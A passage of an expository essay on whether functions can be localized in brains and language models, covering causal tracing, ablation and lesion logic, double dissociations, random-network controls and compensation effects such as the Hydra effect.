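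Kanwisher, Fedorenko and those who agree with them can accept all this and still defend specialized regions, because a task does not necessarily depend on every area that responds to it. Kanwisher's best-known example, an area on the underside of the temporal lobe, responds about twice as strongly to faces as to other objects, and the size of that difference is what counts. For language, there is also evidence from brain damage. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) summarizes studies of people whose injuries were confined to the language areas. These patients had severe trouble with language, but their arithmetic, general reasoning and understanding of other minds were largely intact. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), which Kanwisher and Fedorenko wrote with four colleagues, relies on the same separation when it describes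 a dedicated brain network for language.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, which Fedorenko co-wrote, point out that some people process language on the right side of the brain with no apparent disadvantage, and that children who lose a whole hemisphere can develop almost normally. So neither processing language on the left nor having two hemispheres can be essential to intelligence. But nearly every healthy brain has the same broad set of specialized networks. This makes specialization a better candidate for something intelligence needs, though shared genes and similar upbringings could also explain the similarity.

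The two camps disagree less than they appear to. The evidence from damage is hard to explain unless the language areas are specialized, and Noble's criticism of thresholded maps is also correct. Interpretability researchers produce the same kind of map when they report only the top 1 percent of units. Every network has a top 1 percent on any measure, so finding those units isn't evidence of specialization until someone tests them.

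### Information that a network doesn't use

Bayes' theorem can at best show what a unit's firing indicates, not whether the rest of the network responds to it. Probes have the same limit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work by Abhilasha Ravichander and others, who found that probes detect properties that a network has inherited from its embeddings but doesn't use for its task.

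The usual remedy is to edit the place the probe picked out and see whether the behavior changes. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that this test can mislead badly. The study used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Following an earlier study, Wang and Veitch used probes to find the 16 heads whose activity best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" direction to the output of those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. These results would mislead most readers into concluding that truthfulness sits in the 16 heads.

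But the direction came from the same activity as the probe scores, so it was likely to be poor wherever the probe was poor. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find to each set of heads alone, raising the probability of true answers relative to false ones. With these edits, the random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the results of training the full model. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these edits also matched training the full model, and none of the five heads had a high probe score.

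The experiment shows that we can't infer where a behavior is located from where editing works, because editing worked in far too many places. It doesn't prove that the 16 heads are ordinary, since a trained edit might install a behavior that a head never had. The 16 heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

### Where a fact is stored

Researchers have debated this inference most in the case of factual knowledge. In 2022 Kevin Meng and others introduced causal tracing to find where a language model stores a fact, such as the location of the Space Needle. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) explain the method and test how useful it is for editing models.

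Causal tracing takes three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. In the noised run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the researcher keeps the noise but copies the activity at one token and layer from the clean run. The remaining layers then run as usual.

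The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

If restoring layer 15 at the last piece of "Needle" brought the probability up to 0.47, the effect there would be 0.469 / 0.922, or about 51 percent. In practice researchers restore several neighbouring layers together, often the output of five or ten MLPs, because restoring a single layer recovers little of the probability, and this makes the location less precise.

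Averaged over many facts, the effect was largest in the MLPs of the early-to-middle layers, and Meng's team built an editing method called ROME on this finding. ROME changes the second weight matrix W of one MLP by adding a single product of two vectors:

W′ = W + u vᵀ, so that W′k = Wk + u (v · k)

Here k is the MLP's internal activity when the model processes the subject. The method sets v so that v · k is large for "Space Needle" and small for other subjects. It sets u so that the addition promotes a new answer, such as "Rome". In GPT-J, a 28-layer model, the standard place for the edit is layer 6.

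Hase et al. tested 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found that edits were not more successful at the layers where tracing located the facts. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that ROME and its successor edit, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 succeeded. Across facts, the correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of the edit there was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero.

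They then asked how much of the variation in success each factor explained:

| Used to predict the success of an edit | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, tracing explains only 0.1 percentage points more of the variation in ROME's scores. The comparison is slightly unfair to tracing, because ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation to predict, and much of what the layer explains may be the failure at that last layer. But the high scores also weaken the case for localization, because an edit that works at almost any layer can't show where the original fact was stored.

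The residual stream helps explain this. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so an edited layer can outweigh the signal for "Seattle" without changing the weights that produced it.

Hase and colleagues designed four variants of the editing task to look for a connection between tracing results and editing success. Tracing predicted success to some extent in one variant, which used the noised subject and the true answer, as tracing does. Even in that variant, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

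Later work has complicated the picture without overturning it. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced a single fact, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, through three phrasings. The peak was at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and at layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". The results tended to fall in a similar region of the model, but the peak moved by up to eight layers with the phrasing, so a finding that "the fact is in layer 16" depends on the wording as much as on the fact.

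*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. In both, three ways of locating facts agreed closely. In one model, LLaDA, the layers that tracing ranked highest were also the best ones to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In the other, Dream, edits kept working well beyond those layers, and the correlation was only 0.33. The LLaDA result doesn't conflict with the near-zero correlation that Hase's team found, because it compares whole layers and theirs compared individual facts. Tracing is therefore sometimes a fair guide to a region, but one has to check for each model.

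Even a perfect causal experiment can fail to locate a function in one place. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network in which an input X, either 0 or 1, goes to two units, A and B, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If either unit is switched off, the output is still correct, so the remaining unit looks like the mechanism. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because each has one unit, but a different experiment does. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, which could not be predicted from an explanation that left out A. Forcing B does the same, so both units matter. This is easy to test with two units, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which combinations to force.

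### A language network in language models

AlKhamissi's team tried to carry localization over from brains to neural networks by looking for language as a whole rather than individual facts. They adapted the localizer, a test that Fedorenko uses to find the language areas in each volunteer's brain. People read sentences and strings of invented words, and the researcher marks the tissue that responds more to the sentences. Choosing the area by its response avoids the problem of anatomical boundaries that weakened Poldrack's example of Broca's area.

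AlKhamissi and colleagues gave 18 language models the same 240 sentences and 240 strings, each 12 items long. At the last token, they recorded every entry of the residual stream after each layer. Each entry counted as one unit, so an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with 32 layers of 4,096 entries, has 131,072 units. They used a t-test to compare the size of each unit's activity for sentences and for strings, then ranked the units by the result. They called the top 0.125 to 1 percent of units the model's language network.

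They then switched those units off in ten of the models. After "The quick brown fox", the intact models continue with "jumps over the lazy dog". With 1 percent of random units switched off, most still did, though Gemma-2B replaced the dog with a lamb. With the top 1 percent of language units switched off, Mistral-7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". The table gives scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. Guessing scores 50 percent.

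| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% of language units off | Top 1% of language units off | Random 1% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 83.4 | 81.6 | 74.9 | 81.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 81.1 | 56.3 | 51.6 | 72.2 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 80.6 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 79.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 84.8 | 81.4 | 51.4 | 83.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 83.4 | 75.4 | 61.9 | 82.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.9 | 79.6 | 67.2 | 81.7 |

All ten models lost more performance when the language units were disabled than when random units were. The language units also behaved like the brain's language areas in other ways. They responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words or to nonsense with correct grammar, and least to scrambled nonsense. They responded more to English than to arithmetic or computer code. Small sets of language units predicted recordings from the human language areas better than random units did, but the advantage was no longer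 significant when the researchers used 1 percent of the units.

This is good evidence that the selected units matter. It is less clear that they form a language network. In Gemma-2B, the top 0.125 percent is just 46 units, and removing them brought performance most of the way down to chance. Some entries of the residual stream have unusually large values that a model needs for every task, and a ranking based on the size of activity might pick them up. A random set of units would rarely include them. A fairer control would use units with similarly large activity that don't respond more strongly to sentences.

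The second reason, which also applies to early layers and which AlKhamissi's team acknowledges, is that a model fails at every task if it can't understand the question. The experiment therefore can't separate a language network from a general input network. In people with damaged language areas, that separation is the main evidence for a specialized network.

Tying a function to a layer is also hard when the unit is an entry of the residual stream. Switching off an entry after layer 20 deletes what the embedding and earlier layers wrote there, as well as what layer 20 wrote, so the lost content may have come from layer 3.

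### Reasoning and other minds

The same team tried two more localizers from brain research. To find units for demanding thought, they contrasted hard sums, which used numbers between 100 and 200, with easy ones. To find units for social understanding, they contrasted ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, which also misrepresent the world but don't involve anyone's mind.

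The results varied between models. Switching off the "hard thinking" units lowered Phi-3.5-Mini's score on a mathematics test from 40 to 32 percent, while switching off random units did not cause a similar drop. Qwen2.5-3B's score fell from 49 to 40 percent, but switching off random units lowered it just as much. The researchers found signs of specialization for reasoning in three of the ten models, and for social understanding in four. On questions about false beliefs, switching off Qwen2.5-3B's social units lowered its score from 82 to 77 percent, while switching off random units lowered it to 47 percent.

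In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, with up to 90 billion parameters. They added the least responsive units as a control. Switching off the most responsive units did no more harm than switching off the controls on any of the six benchmarks, and on one mathematics test, switching off the least responsive units did the most harm. On all three social tests, switching off the units from the arithmetic localizer did more damage than switching off those from the social one, a result that would lead a neuroscientist to reject the localizer if it appeared in patients.

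The failure could lie in the method instead of the models. Ten stories are few, and a unit that responds differently to two kinds of text need not affect the answer. Han and colleagues instead picked neurons by estimating how much each one's activity changes the model's choice between two answers. Switching off the most important neurons for one task lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percent on other tasks of the same kind and 2.5 percent on tasks of other kinds. Switching off neurons for language tasks hardly affected the reasoning tasks, a separation that the localizer study couldn't show.

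Neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning were all concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, though language neurons also appeared in early layers. The four groups of neurons largely did not overlap. If that is right, these functions do have locations, but a layer is too large a unit to pick them out, just as Broca's area was too large a unit in the brain.

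### Grammar neurons

In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) looked for neurons tied to parts of speech in Llama-3-8B. They gave the model unfinished sentences and scored each MLP neuron by its contribution to the predicted word. They kept neurons that often ranked high and whose rankings differed between nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. This left 5,228 of 458,752 neurons, about 1.1 percent, spread across all 32 layers.

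Switching off these neurons changed the part of speech of the predicted word in 41.2 percent of cases, compared with 3.6 percent for random neurons. The rate was highest for adjectives, at 59 percent, and lowest for nouns, at 22 percent. A classifier given only a list of which of 97 neurons in the last layer had contributed strongly identified the part of speech correctly 91 percent of the time.

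The classifier's result is less impressive than it sounds because its input, a list of the neurons that contributed most to the choice of word, already contained part of the answer. The ablation is better evidence, but Saki Norouzi and colleagues tested only the predicted part of speech, so we don't know whether the damaged model could still add, recall a capital, or write a sensible sentence. This study has a more specific target than the language network study and a similar control, but it also leaves open what else the neurons do.

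Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, were more careful about the selection. They took 67 points of English grammar, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each, and searched seven models for the 1 percent of units that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. When they split each set of pairs in half, both halves selected much the same units, with an overlap of 63 to 95 percent. To check that this overlap didn't come from the templates or from units with unusually large activity, they repeated the test with only correct sentences, labelling half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and the overlap fell to 1 percent.

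Switching off the units for a point of grammar lowered accuracy on it by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average drop ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek, where the effects were inconsistent. Switching off units was no more likely to lower accuracy on the points of grammar with the most reliable units than on others. Like causal tracing, the method finds a stable location that doesn't predict the effect of intervening there.

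The units for agreement between subject and verb, between a noun and its determiner ("these books"), and between a pronoun and the word it refers to partly overlapped. Units for other textbook categories, such as quantifiers, had little in common. No unit in any model served all 67 points of grammar. On this evidence, agreement is a functional category in these models, but grammar as a whole is not.

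### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009 Craig Bennett and others put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found active voxels in its brain. The scan had about 8,000 voxels, and the threshold let through one in a thousand by chance, so noise alone should have produced about eight active voxels. Sixteen passed the threshold, but none did after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

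*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the dead salmon test to neural networks. In place of the salmon, it uses BERT with random weights, a model that has learned nothing. When the model processed 300 film reviews, some of its activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe on its layers predicted this better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests removes the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss. It is real, because different words produce different activity even when the weights are random.

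Other methods can also produce plausible results on networks with random weights. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a decision, can look just as sensible after the network's weights are randomized. Sparse autoencoders, which break activity down into many features that are mostly inactive, find easily interpretable features in random transformers. Even some causal methods, which match parts of a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm, can find a match in a random network if the mapping is allowed to be flexible enough.

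The proposed remedy is to repeat the untrained control many times, with fresh random weights each time, and count how often a random copy does at least as well as the trained network:

p = (1 + number of random copies that match or beat the trained network) / (1 + number of copies)

Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21.

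Comparing BERT with 100 random copies changed the results considerably. Probes for positive and negative reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test found no difference between them and probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, it found a difference only in the middle layers. Without this control, a study would have reported that every layer of BERT "represents sentiment".

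A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, much of which may come straight from the embedding. The comparison measures what training has added, which is what matters when crediting a layer with a function.

A third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation. With the same embeddings but randomized layers above them, the figure fell to about 38 percent by the last layer. In the trained model it rose slightly, and by the final layers the gap between the two was far too large to be chance. Here the later layers did add some geographic information, but most of what the probes recovered was already in the embeddings.

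## Lesion: inferring a part's function from damage

To find out whether a model uses the information that a probe finds in a layer, researchers damage the layer and see what the model can no longer do. Neurologists have reasoned about injured people in this way since Broca examined Leborgne's brain:

1. Part P is gone, and nothing else has changed.
2. The system now fails at task T.
3. It still performs other tasks.
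4. Therefore P performs T.

The conclusion goes further than the premises. If the premises are true, the system needs P for T, at least under the test conditions, but we still don't know what P contributes.

In 1961 the psychologist Richard Gregory used a radio to show how damage can mislead people about a part's function. Removing one of several resistors can make a radio howl, and someone who knew no electronics might conclude that the resistor's job was to suppress howling. Gregory complained that neurophysiologists had postulated "suppressor regions" in the brain on similar grounds. The resistor may actually set the voltage at which an amplifier works. Without it, some of the amplified sound can leak back into the input and be amplified again and again. Similarly, Mistral-7B kept writing "fool" after losing its "language units", but this doesn't show that those units normally suppress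 the word.

Sometimes the inference gives the right answer. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers hit with a hammer, picks out the few with faulty displays, and finds that their damage overlaps at the video card, which does run the display. The method works here because engineers built a separate part for the task the neuropsychologist tested. A researcher studying a brain or a trained network is still trying to find out whether such parts exist.

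### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the lesion method on a machine that people already understand, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari game console used a nearly identical version. Engineers had already photographed the chip under a microscope and traced its connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate its 3,510 transistors (tiny switches) accurately enough to run the original games.

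In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on, then tried to start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They counted a game as having failed to run if the processor never drew its first frame.

| Games lost | Number of transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
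| One | 186 | 5% |
| None | 1,565 | 45% |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

Removing any one of the 186 transistors in the third row stops one game and leaves the other two running. The lesion argument wrongly implies that some of these transistors have the function of running Donkey Kong. The 6502 went on sale in 1975, six years before the game came out, so none of its transistors was designed to run it.

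Jonas and Kording explain that the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition. Suppose one transistor carries a 1 from the eights place to the sixteens place when the chip adds binary numbers. Without that transistor, 9 + 4 still gives 13, because the sum doesn't need this carry, but 9 + 9 gives 2 instead of 18. If only Donkey Kong's startup code happens to need the carry, only Donkey Kong fails. If a fourth game also needed it, the transistor would no longer look specific to Donkey Kong.

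The misdescription comes from the choice of tasks, because a game uses many operations at once, as does a test of "grammar" or "reasoning" in a language model. Jonas and Kording write that their lesions would have been more meaningful if they could have controlled which instructions the chip was running. If the chip had run a program that only added, the lesions would have pointed to the adder.

Recording the transistors' activity didn't solve the problem either. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the pixel just drawn, although Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors had no direct role in setting that brightness.

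A chip running games is a poor model of a brain in several ways. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and have far more inputs than a transistor. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* adds that neuroscience methods have worked better on brains than on the chip. For example, surgeons can evoke vivid experiences with weak currents, and researchers can erase particular memories in animals. The post attributes the difference to the chip's separately engineered levels, which neither brains nor trained networks have.

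Jonas and Kording reply that they see little reason to expect the same methods to be more meaningful on a brain. Function is only approximately localized in brains too, and Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's. The objection weakens any general pessimism about neuroscience, but the lesion argument is still invalid, because one system in which it fails is enough to show that. Anyone who uses it on a language model needs another reason to think that the model's parts match the tasks.

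### One resource and two unequal tasks

When damage disrupts one task but spares others, the damage may seem specific to that task, but a simpler explanation is that the task demands more of the damaged part. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) illustrates this with a damaged knee. Someone with this injury may walk normally but be unable to run, because running demands more of the knee, even though walking needs it too.

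Suppose that a network has 100 interchangeable units and that two tasks both use all of them. The easy task needs 40 working units for a perfect score and the hard task needs 80. With r units left and a requirement of d,

score = 100 × min(1, r / d)

| Units left | Easy task (d = 40) | Hard task (d = 80) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | 100 | 75 |
| 40 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 25 |

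A single dissociation, in which damage impairs one task but not another, doesn't show that the damaged part is specialized for the impaired task. For example, removing 60 units from a network with no specialized units might halve performance on a hard task and leave performance on an easy task perfect. Removing any other 60 units would have the same effect.

Many ablations impair one task and spare another. Removing the J-space from Claude, for example, impaired its answers to two-step questions but not its judgements of sentiment. The two-step questions could need more of something that both tasks use.

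### Why researchers wanted a double dissociation

Damage to the temporal lobes impaired people's ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. Perhaps both abilities depended on the temporal lobes, and sight was merely more vulnerable. To rule this out, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed in 1955 looking for a patient with damage elsewhere who could still tell things apart by sight but not by touch. If sight were merely more vulnerable, no one should show this reverse pattern. Teuber called the two patterns together a double dissociation and said this was needed for "conclusive proof".

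Memory research soon provided a famous double dissociation. Henry Molaison could still repeat six digits despite his memory loss. In 1969, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described a patient known as KF, who could repeat only the first of two digits but learned new pairs of words normally. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) reports that Shallice at first told Warrington such a patient was theoretically impossible. Under the leading theory, everything had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, so damage to short-term memory should have impaired both.

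But a single shared resource can produce what looks like a double dissociation. Suppose the score on task I stays at 100 until fewer than 60 units remain, then falls by 5 points for each further unit lost, while the score on task II always equals the number of units left.

| | Units left | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| Patient B | 45 | 25 | 45 |

Patient A does better on task I than on task II, and patient B does better on task II than on task I. However, B is worse than A on both tasks, because B has lost more.

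Shallice showed in 1988 how to exclude this explanation. A must do better than B on task I, and B must do better than A on task II. Write f and g for the scores on the two tasks as functions of the remaining resource r. If losing some of the resource never improves a score, then

r_A ≥ r_B implies f(r_A) ≥ f(r_B) and g(r_A) ≥ g(r_B)

so the patient with more of the resource does at least as well on both tasks. Molaison and KF pass this test, since Molaison was better at repeating digits and KF was better at learning. A researcher comparing two ablations of a language model should therefore compare the ablations with each other on each task, not just one task with another after each ablation.

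### Two lesions in a network that reads

In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) examined a double dissociation that passes this stricter test. One patient, CAV, read aloud 55 percent of abstract words but only 36 percent of concrete ones. Another, PW, read 67 percent of concrete words and 13 percent of abstract ones. The obvious explanation is that the brain has separate parts for abstract and concrete words.

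The network that Plaut studied had no such parts. According to Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, it learned to pronounce 40 words by first turning their letters into a pattern over 98 features of meaning. A group of "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and pulled an incomplete pattern toward a familiar one. Concrete words had more features than abstract words, on the assumption that their meanings are richer.

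Cutting connections on the way from letters to meaning harmed abstract words more than concrete ones, while cutting connections to the clean-up units had the opposite effect. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words, which had richer patterns, relied more on the recurrent connections and therefore less on the direct ones.

A simplified calculation shows how this works. Let D and C be the working fractions of the direct path and the clean-up path:

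abstract = 100 × (0.8 D + 0.2 C)

concrete = 100 × (0.4 D + 0.6 C)

| Damage | Abstract words | Concrete words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Half of the direct path | 60 | 80 |
| Half of the clean-up path | 90 | 70 |

This is a full double dissociation, although both kinds of word use both paths.

Bullinaria objects that Plaut's result depends on what one calls a module. The two lesion sites did different jobs, so the double dissociation reflected a real difference between them. This objection is fair, and a researcher may conclude from the result that the two sites contribute differently, but calling one "the abstract-word part" would repeat the Donkey Kong mistake.

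Malharin and colleagues tested whether an even simpler network would behave the same way. The network had only letter units and meaning units, and learned 80 words, including concrete ones like "flea" and abstract ones like "plea". They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each to serve as 100 simulated patients, and cut 10 to 80 percent of the connections at random. Damage to the connections between letter and meaning units usually hurt performance on abstract words more, but at every level of damage some simulated patients did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among meaning units hurt performance on concrete words more, apart from a few borderline cases.

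The reversals after damage to the same set of connections are weaker evidence than Plaut's results from two sites. Malharin and colleagues counted any network that did worse on one kind of word, so some of the reversals may be due to chance. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, describe apparent double dissociations as the two tails of a bell curve. If the difference between two tasks averages zero across 100 damaged networks, with a standard deviation of 5 points, two or three networks will favor each task by more than 10 points. Reporting only the most extreme network on each side would give the appearance of a double dissociation.

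Accidental double dissociations are more likely in small networks, because cutting one connection can change the answer. Bullinaria recommends using tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task needs, and reports that the accidental dissociations disappear in networks that large.

Davies lists further explanations that a double dissociation leaves open. The two tasks may share most of their machinery and differ in only a few parts, or there may be no separate parts at all. For example, one person may have a blind spot 9 degrees from the centre of the visual field and another a blind spot at 15 degrees. Each can see where the other is blind, but the cells for the two places belong to one continuous map. Davies therefore treats a double dissociation as evidence that can favor one theory over another, not as proof. Chater likewise concludes that double dissociation can't,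 as a general principle, reliably uncover cognitive structure, and that each case needs other evidence.

Plaut's explanation is the likely one in a transformer, since every task passes through every layer. If ablating layer 3 impaired spelling more and ablating layer 30 impaired arithmetic more, both layers might still contribute to both tasks, in different proportions.

### What to put in place of the missing part

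The lesion argument also assumes that the researcher has removed the part and changed nothing else. In a language model, whether this holds depends on what replaces the part's output. Researchers commonly use zeros, the part's average output over many prompts, or its output on a different prompt.

These replacements can give different results because they remove different things. Write a part's output as c = μ + s, where μ is its average and s varies with the prompt. Let v be the average squared length of s, and let s′ be the value of s on an unrelated prompt.

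| Replacement | Change to the stream | Average squared size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −μ − s | \|μ\|² + v |
| Mean | −s | v |
| Resampled | s′ − s | 2v |

Suppose an attention head outputs 9 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 11 when it is plural, and both are equally common. Its output then has mean μ = 10 and variance v = 1. The average squared change in the output is 101 if we replace it with zero, 1 if we replace it with the mean, and 2 if we replace it with the head's output on a randomly chosen sentence (resampling).

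Later layers may have come to rely on the constant 10, although it carries no information about the sentence. Replacing the output with zero removes this constant and may ruin every task. Replacing it with the mean removes only the information about grammatical number, but the head never writes the mean value, 10. Resampling always gives a value that the head writes, but half the time it is the wrong one, so later layers receive, for example, the plural signal in a sentence with a singular subject. A large effect after resampling can therefore come from false information as well as missing information.

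Training adjusts the later layers only for activity that occurs during training, so they may respond unpredictably to activity outside the usual range. A failure may therefore result from strange input rather than the loss of the part's function. Deleting a whole layer amounts to replacing its output with zero, which may be one reason deleting the first layer was so destructive. Even a resampled output, normal in itself, may combine unusually with the rest of the stream.

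The choice of other prompts matters too. If a researcher studies questions about sport and takes every replacement from other questions about sport, the ablation doesn't remove the information that the topic is sport.

### When later layers compensate

Lesions can also lead us to underestimate a part, because removing one that does important work may cause no visible deficit. Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues note in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain* that damage to one side of the brain often has little effect, while damage to both sides can be catastrophic, even when the total damage is the same. They found the same difference in an artificial network.

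McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each attention layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when the researchers replace the layer's output and let the rest of the network run. They took replacements from 15 other prompts because the result varied a lot between replacements.

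For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since damage can also upset later layers. In one example, the team ablated the attention part of layer 18, and attention in layer 20 then contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation.

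In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. So if a layer normally adds 2 points to the score of the right answer, removing it may cost only

2 − 0.7 × 2 = 0.6 points

and a layer that adds 0.6 points without any compensation looks equally important.

At layer 23, the size of the direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in the compensation, and almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs. Mostly, the late MLPs had less to suppress, so the image of new heads growing fits that layer poorly.

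McGrath and colleagues use a tiny model to show why a lesion can't distinguish suppression from backup. The model's output is y = x + f, where x is the contribution of the part under study, normally 5, and f is the response of later parts.

| Later parts | f with x intact | y with x intact | f with x removed | y with x removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel x | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace x if it is missing | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

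In both cases, removing x leaves the output unchanged. But x contributes nothing to the final result when the later parts cancel it, and normally produces that result without them when they act only as a backup.

It is not clear why a network would learn to repair damage that never occurs in normal use. An earlier study found "backup heads" in GPT-2 Small and suggested dropout as the cause. Dropout switches off random units during training, so the network has to learn to work without them. But the model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They guess that training occasionally breaks parts of the network, but they did not test this.

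More recent work suggests that some compensation is a by-product of normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one added. The cosine similarity between the two contributions averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. The pattern was absent early in training, so it doesn't come from the architecture alone. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion.

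A removed layer looks less important than its output suggests when a later layer normally cancels part of that output. Suppose layer a adds c to the stream and layer b adds −k c in response, leaving (1 − k) c. Removing a also removes b's correction, so the net loss is only (1 − k) c. If the two contributions have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 between them means that k is 0.2, so b cancels a fifth of a's contribution.

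A fifth is much less than 70 percent, and Patrawala and colleagues found these corrections mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, before the compensation at layer 23. They found no such pattern in GPT-2, even though it has backup heads and kept most of its predictions when Lad and colleagues deleted single layers. Correction between neighbours therefore explains at most part of the self-repair.

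It may also make an ablation's effect depend on where in the text the researcher measures it. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala's team counted an average of 12.4 corrections at a line break and 7.6 at the word "sustainability". They suggest that tokens whose meaning depends more on the surrounding text need more correction.

### What a good ablation study contains

These problems suggest how to test a causal claim about early layers. Suppose a researcher thinks that 20 attention heads join the pieces of words that the tokenizer has split. The researcher asks a model for the meanings of split words and whole words, replaces the heads' outputs, and gets these invented scores:

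| Heads replaced | Split words | Whole words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 91% |
| 20 random heads (average of 100 sets) | 87% | 88% |
| 5 of the chosen heads | 81% | 90% |
| 10 of the chosen heads | 66% | 89% |
| All 20 chosen heads | 38% | 86% |

The random heads should come from the same layers and have outputs of similar size, a control that the study of the language network lacked. Besides taking the average, the researcher should count how many of the 100 random sets lowered the score on split words at least as much as the chosen heads did. If none did, the calculation used for the random copies of BERT gives p = 1/101.

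Increasing the damage in steps helps to detect activity outside the normal range. If the heads share the work, the score should decline steadily, as in the table. If it instead stayed at 90 percent and then collapsed when the researcher replaced one head, that replacement might have pushed the residual stream outside its normal range. Repeating the experiment with both mean and resampled outputs would help to check this.

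The split and whole words must also be equally common in the training data. Rare words are more likely to be split, and Bullinaria's simulations show that damaged networks lose rarely trained items sooner. This problem misled earlier research on verbs. In 1993 Virginia Marchman found that a damaged network kept irregular past tenses better than regular ones, but it had been trained on the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often. When Bullinaria controlled for frequency, the regular items survived better. Even when the words are equally common, an ablation might hurt split words more just because they need more of a shared resource. A different ablation that hurt whole words more than split words would count against that explanation.

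Finally, the researcher should try restoring the heads, as in causal tracing, as well as removing them. Removal and restoration answer different questions, as a system with two parts, A and B, shows:

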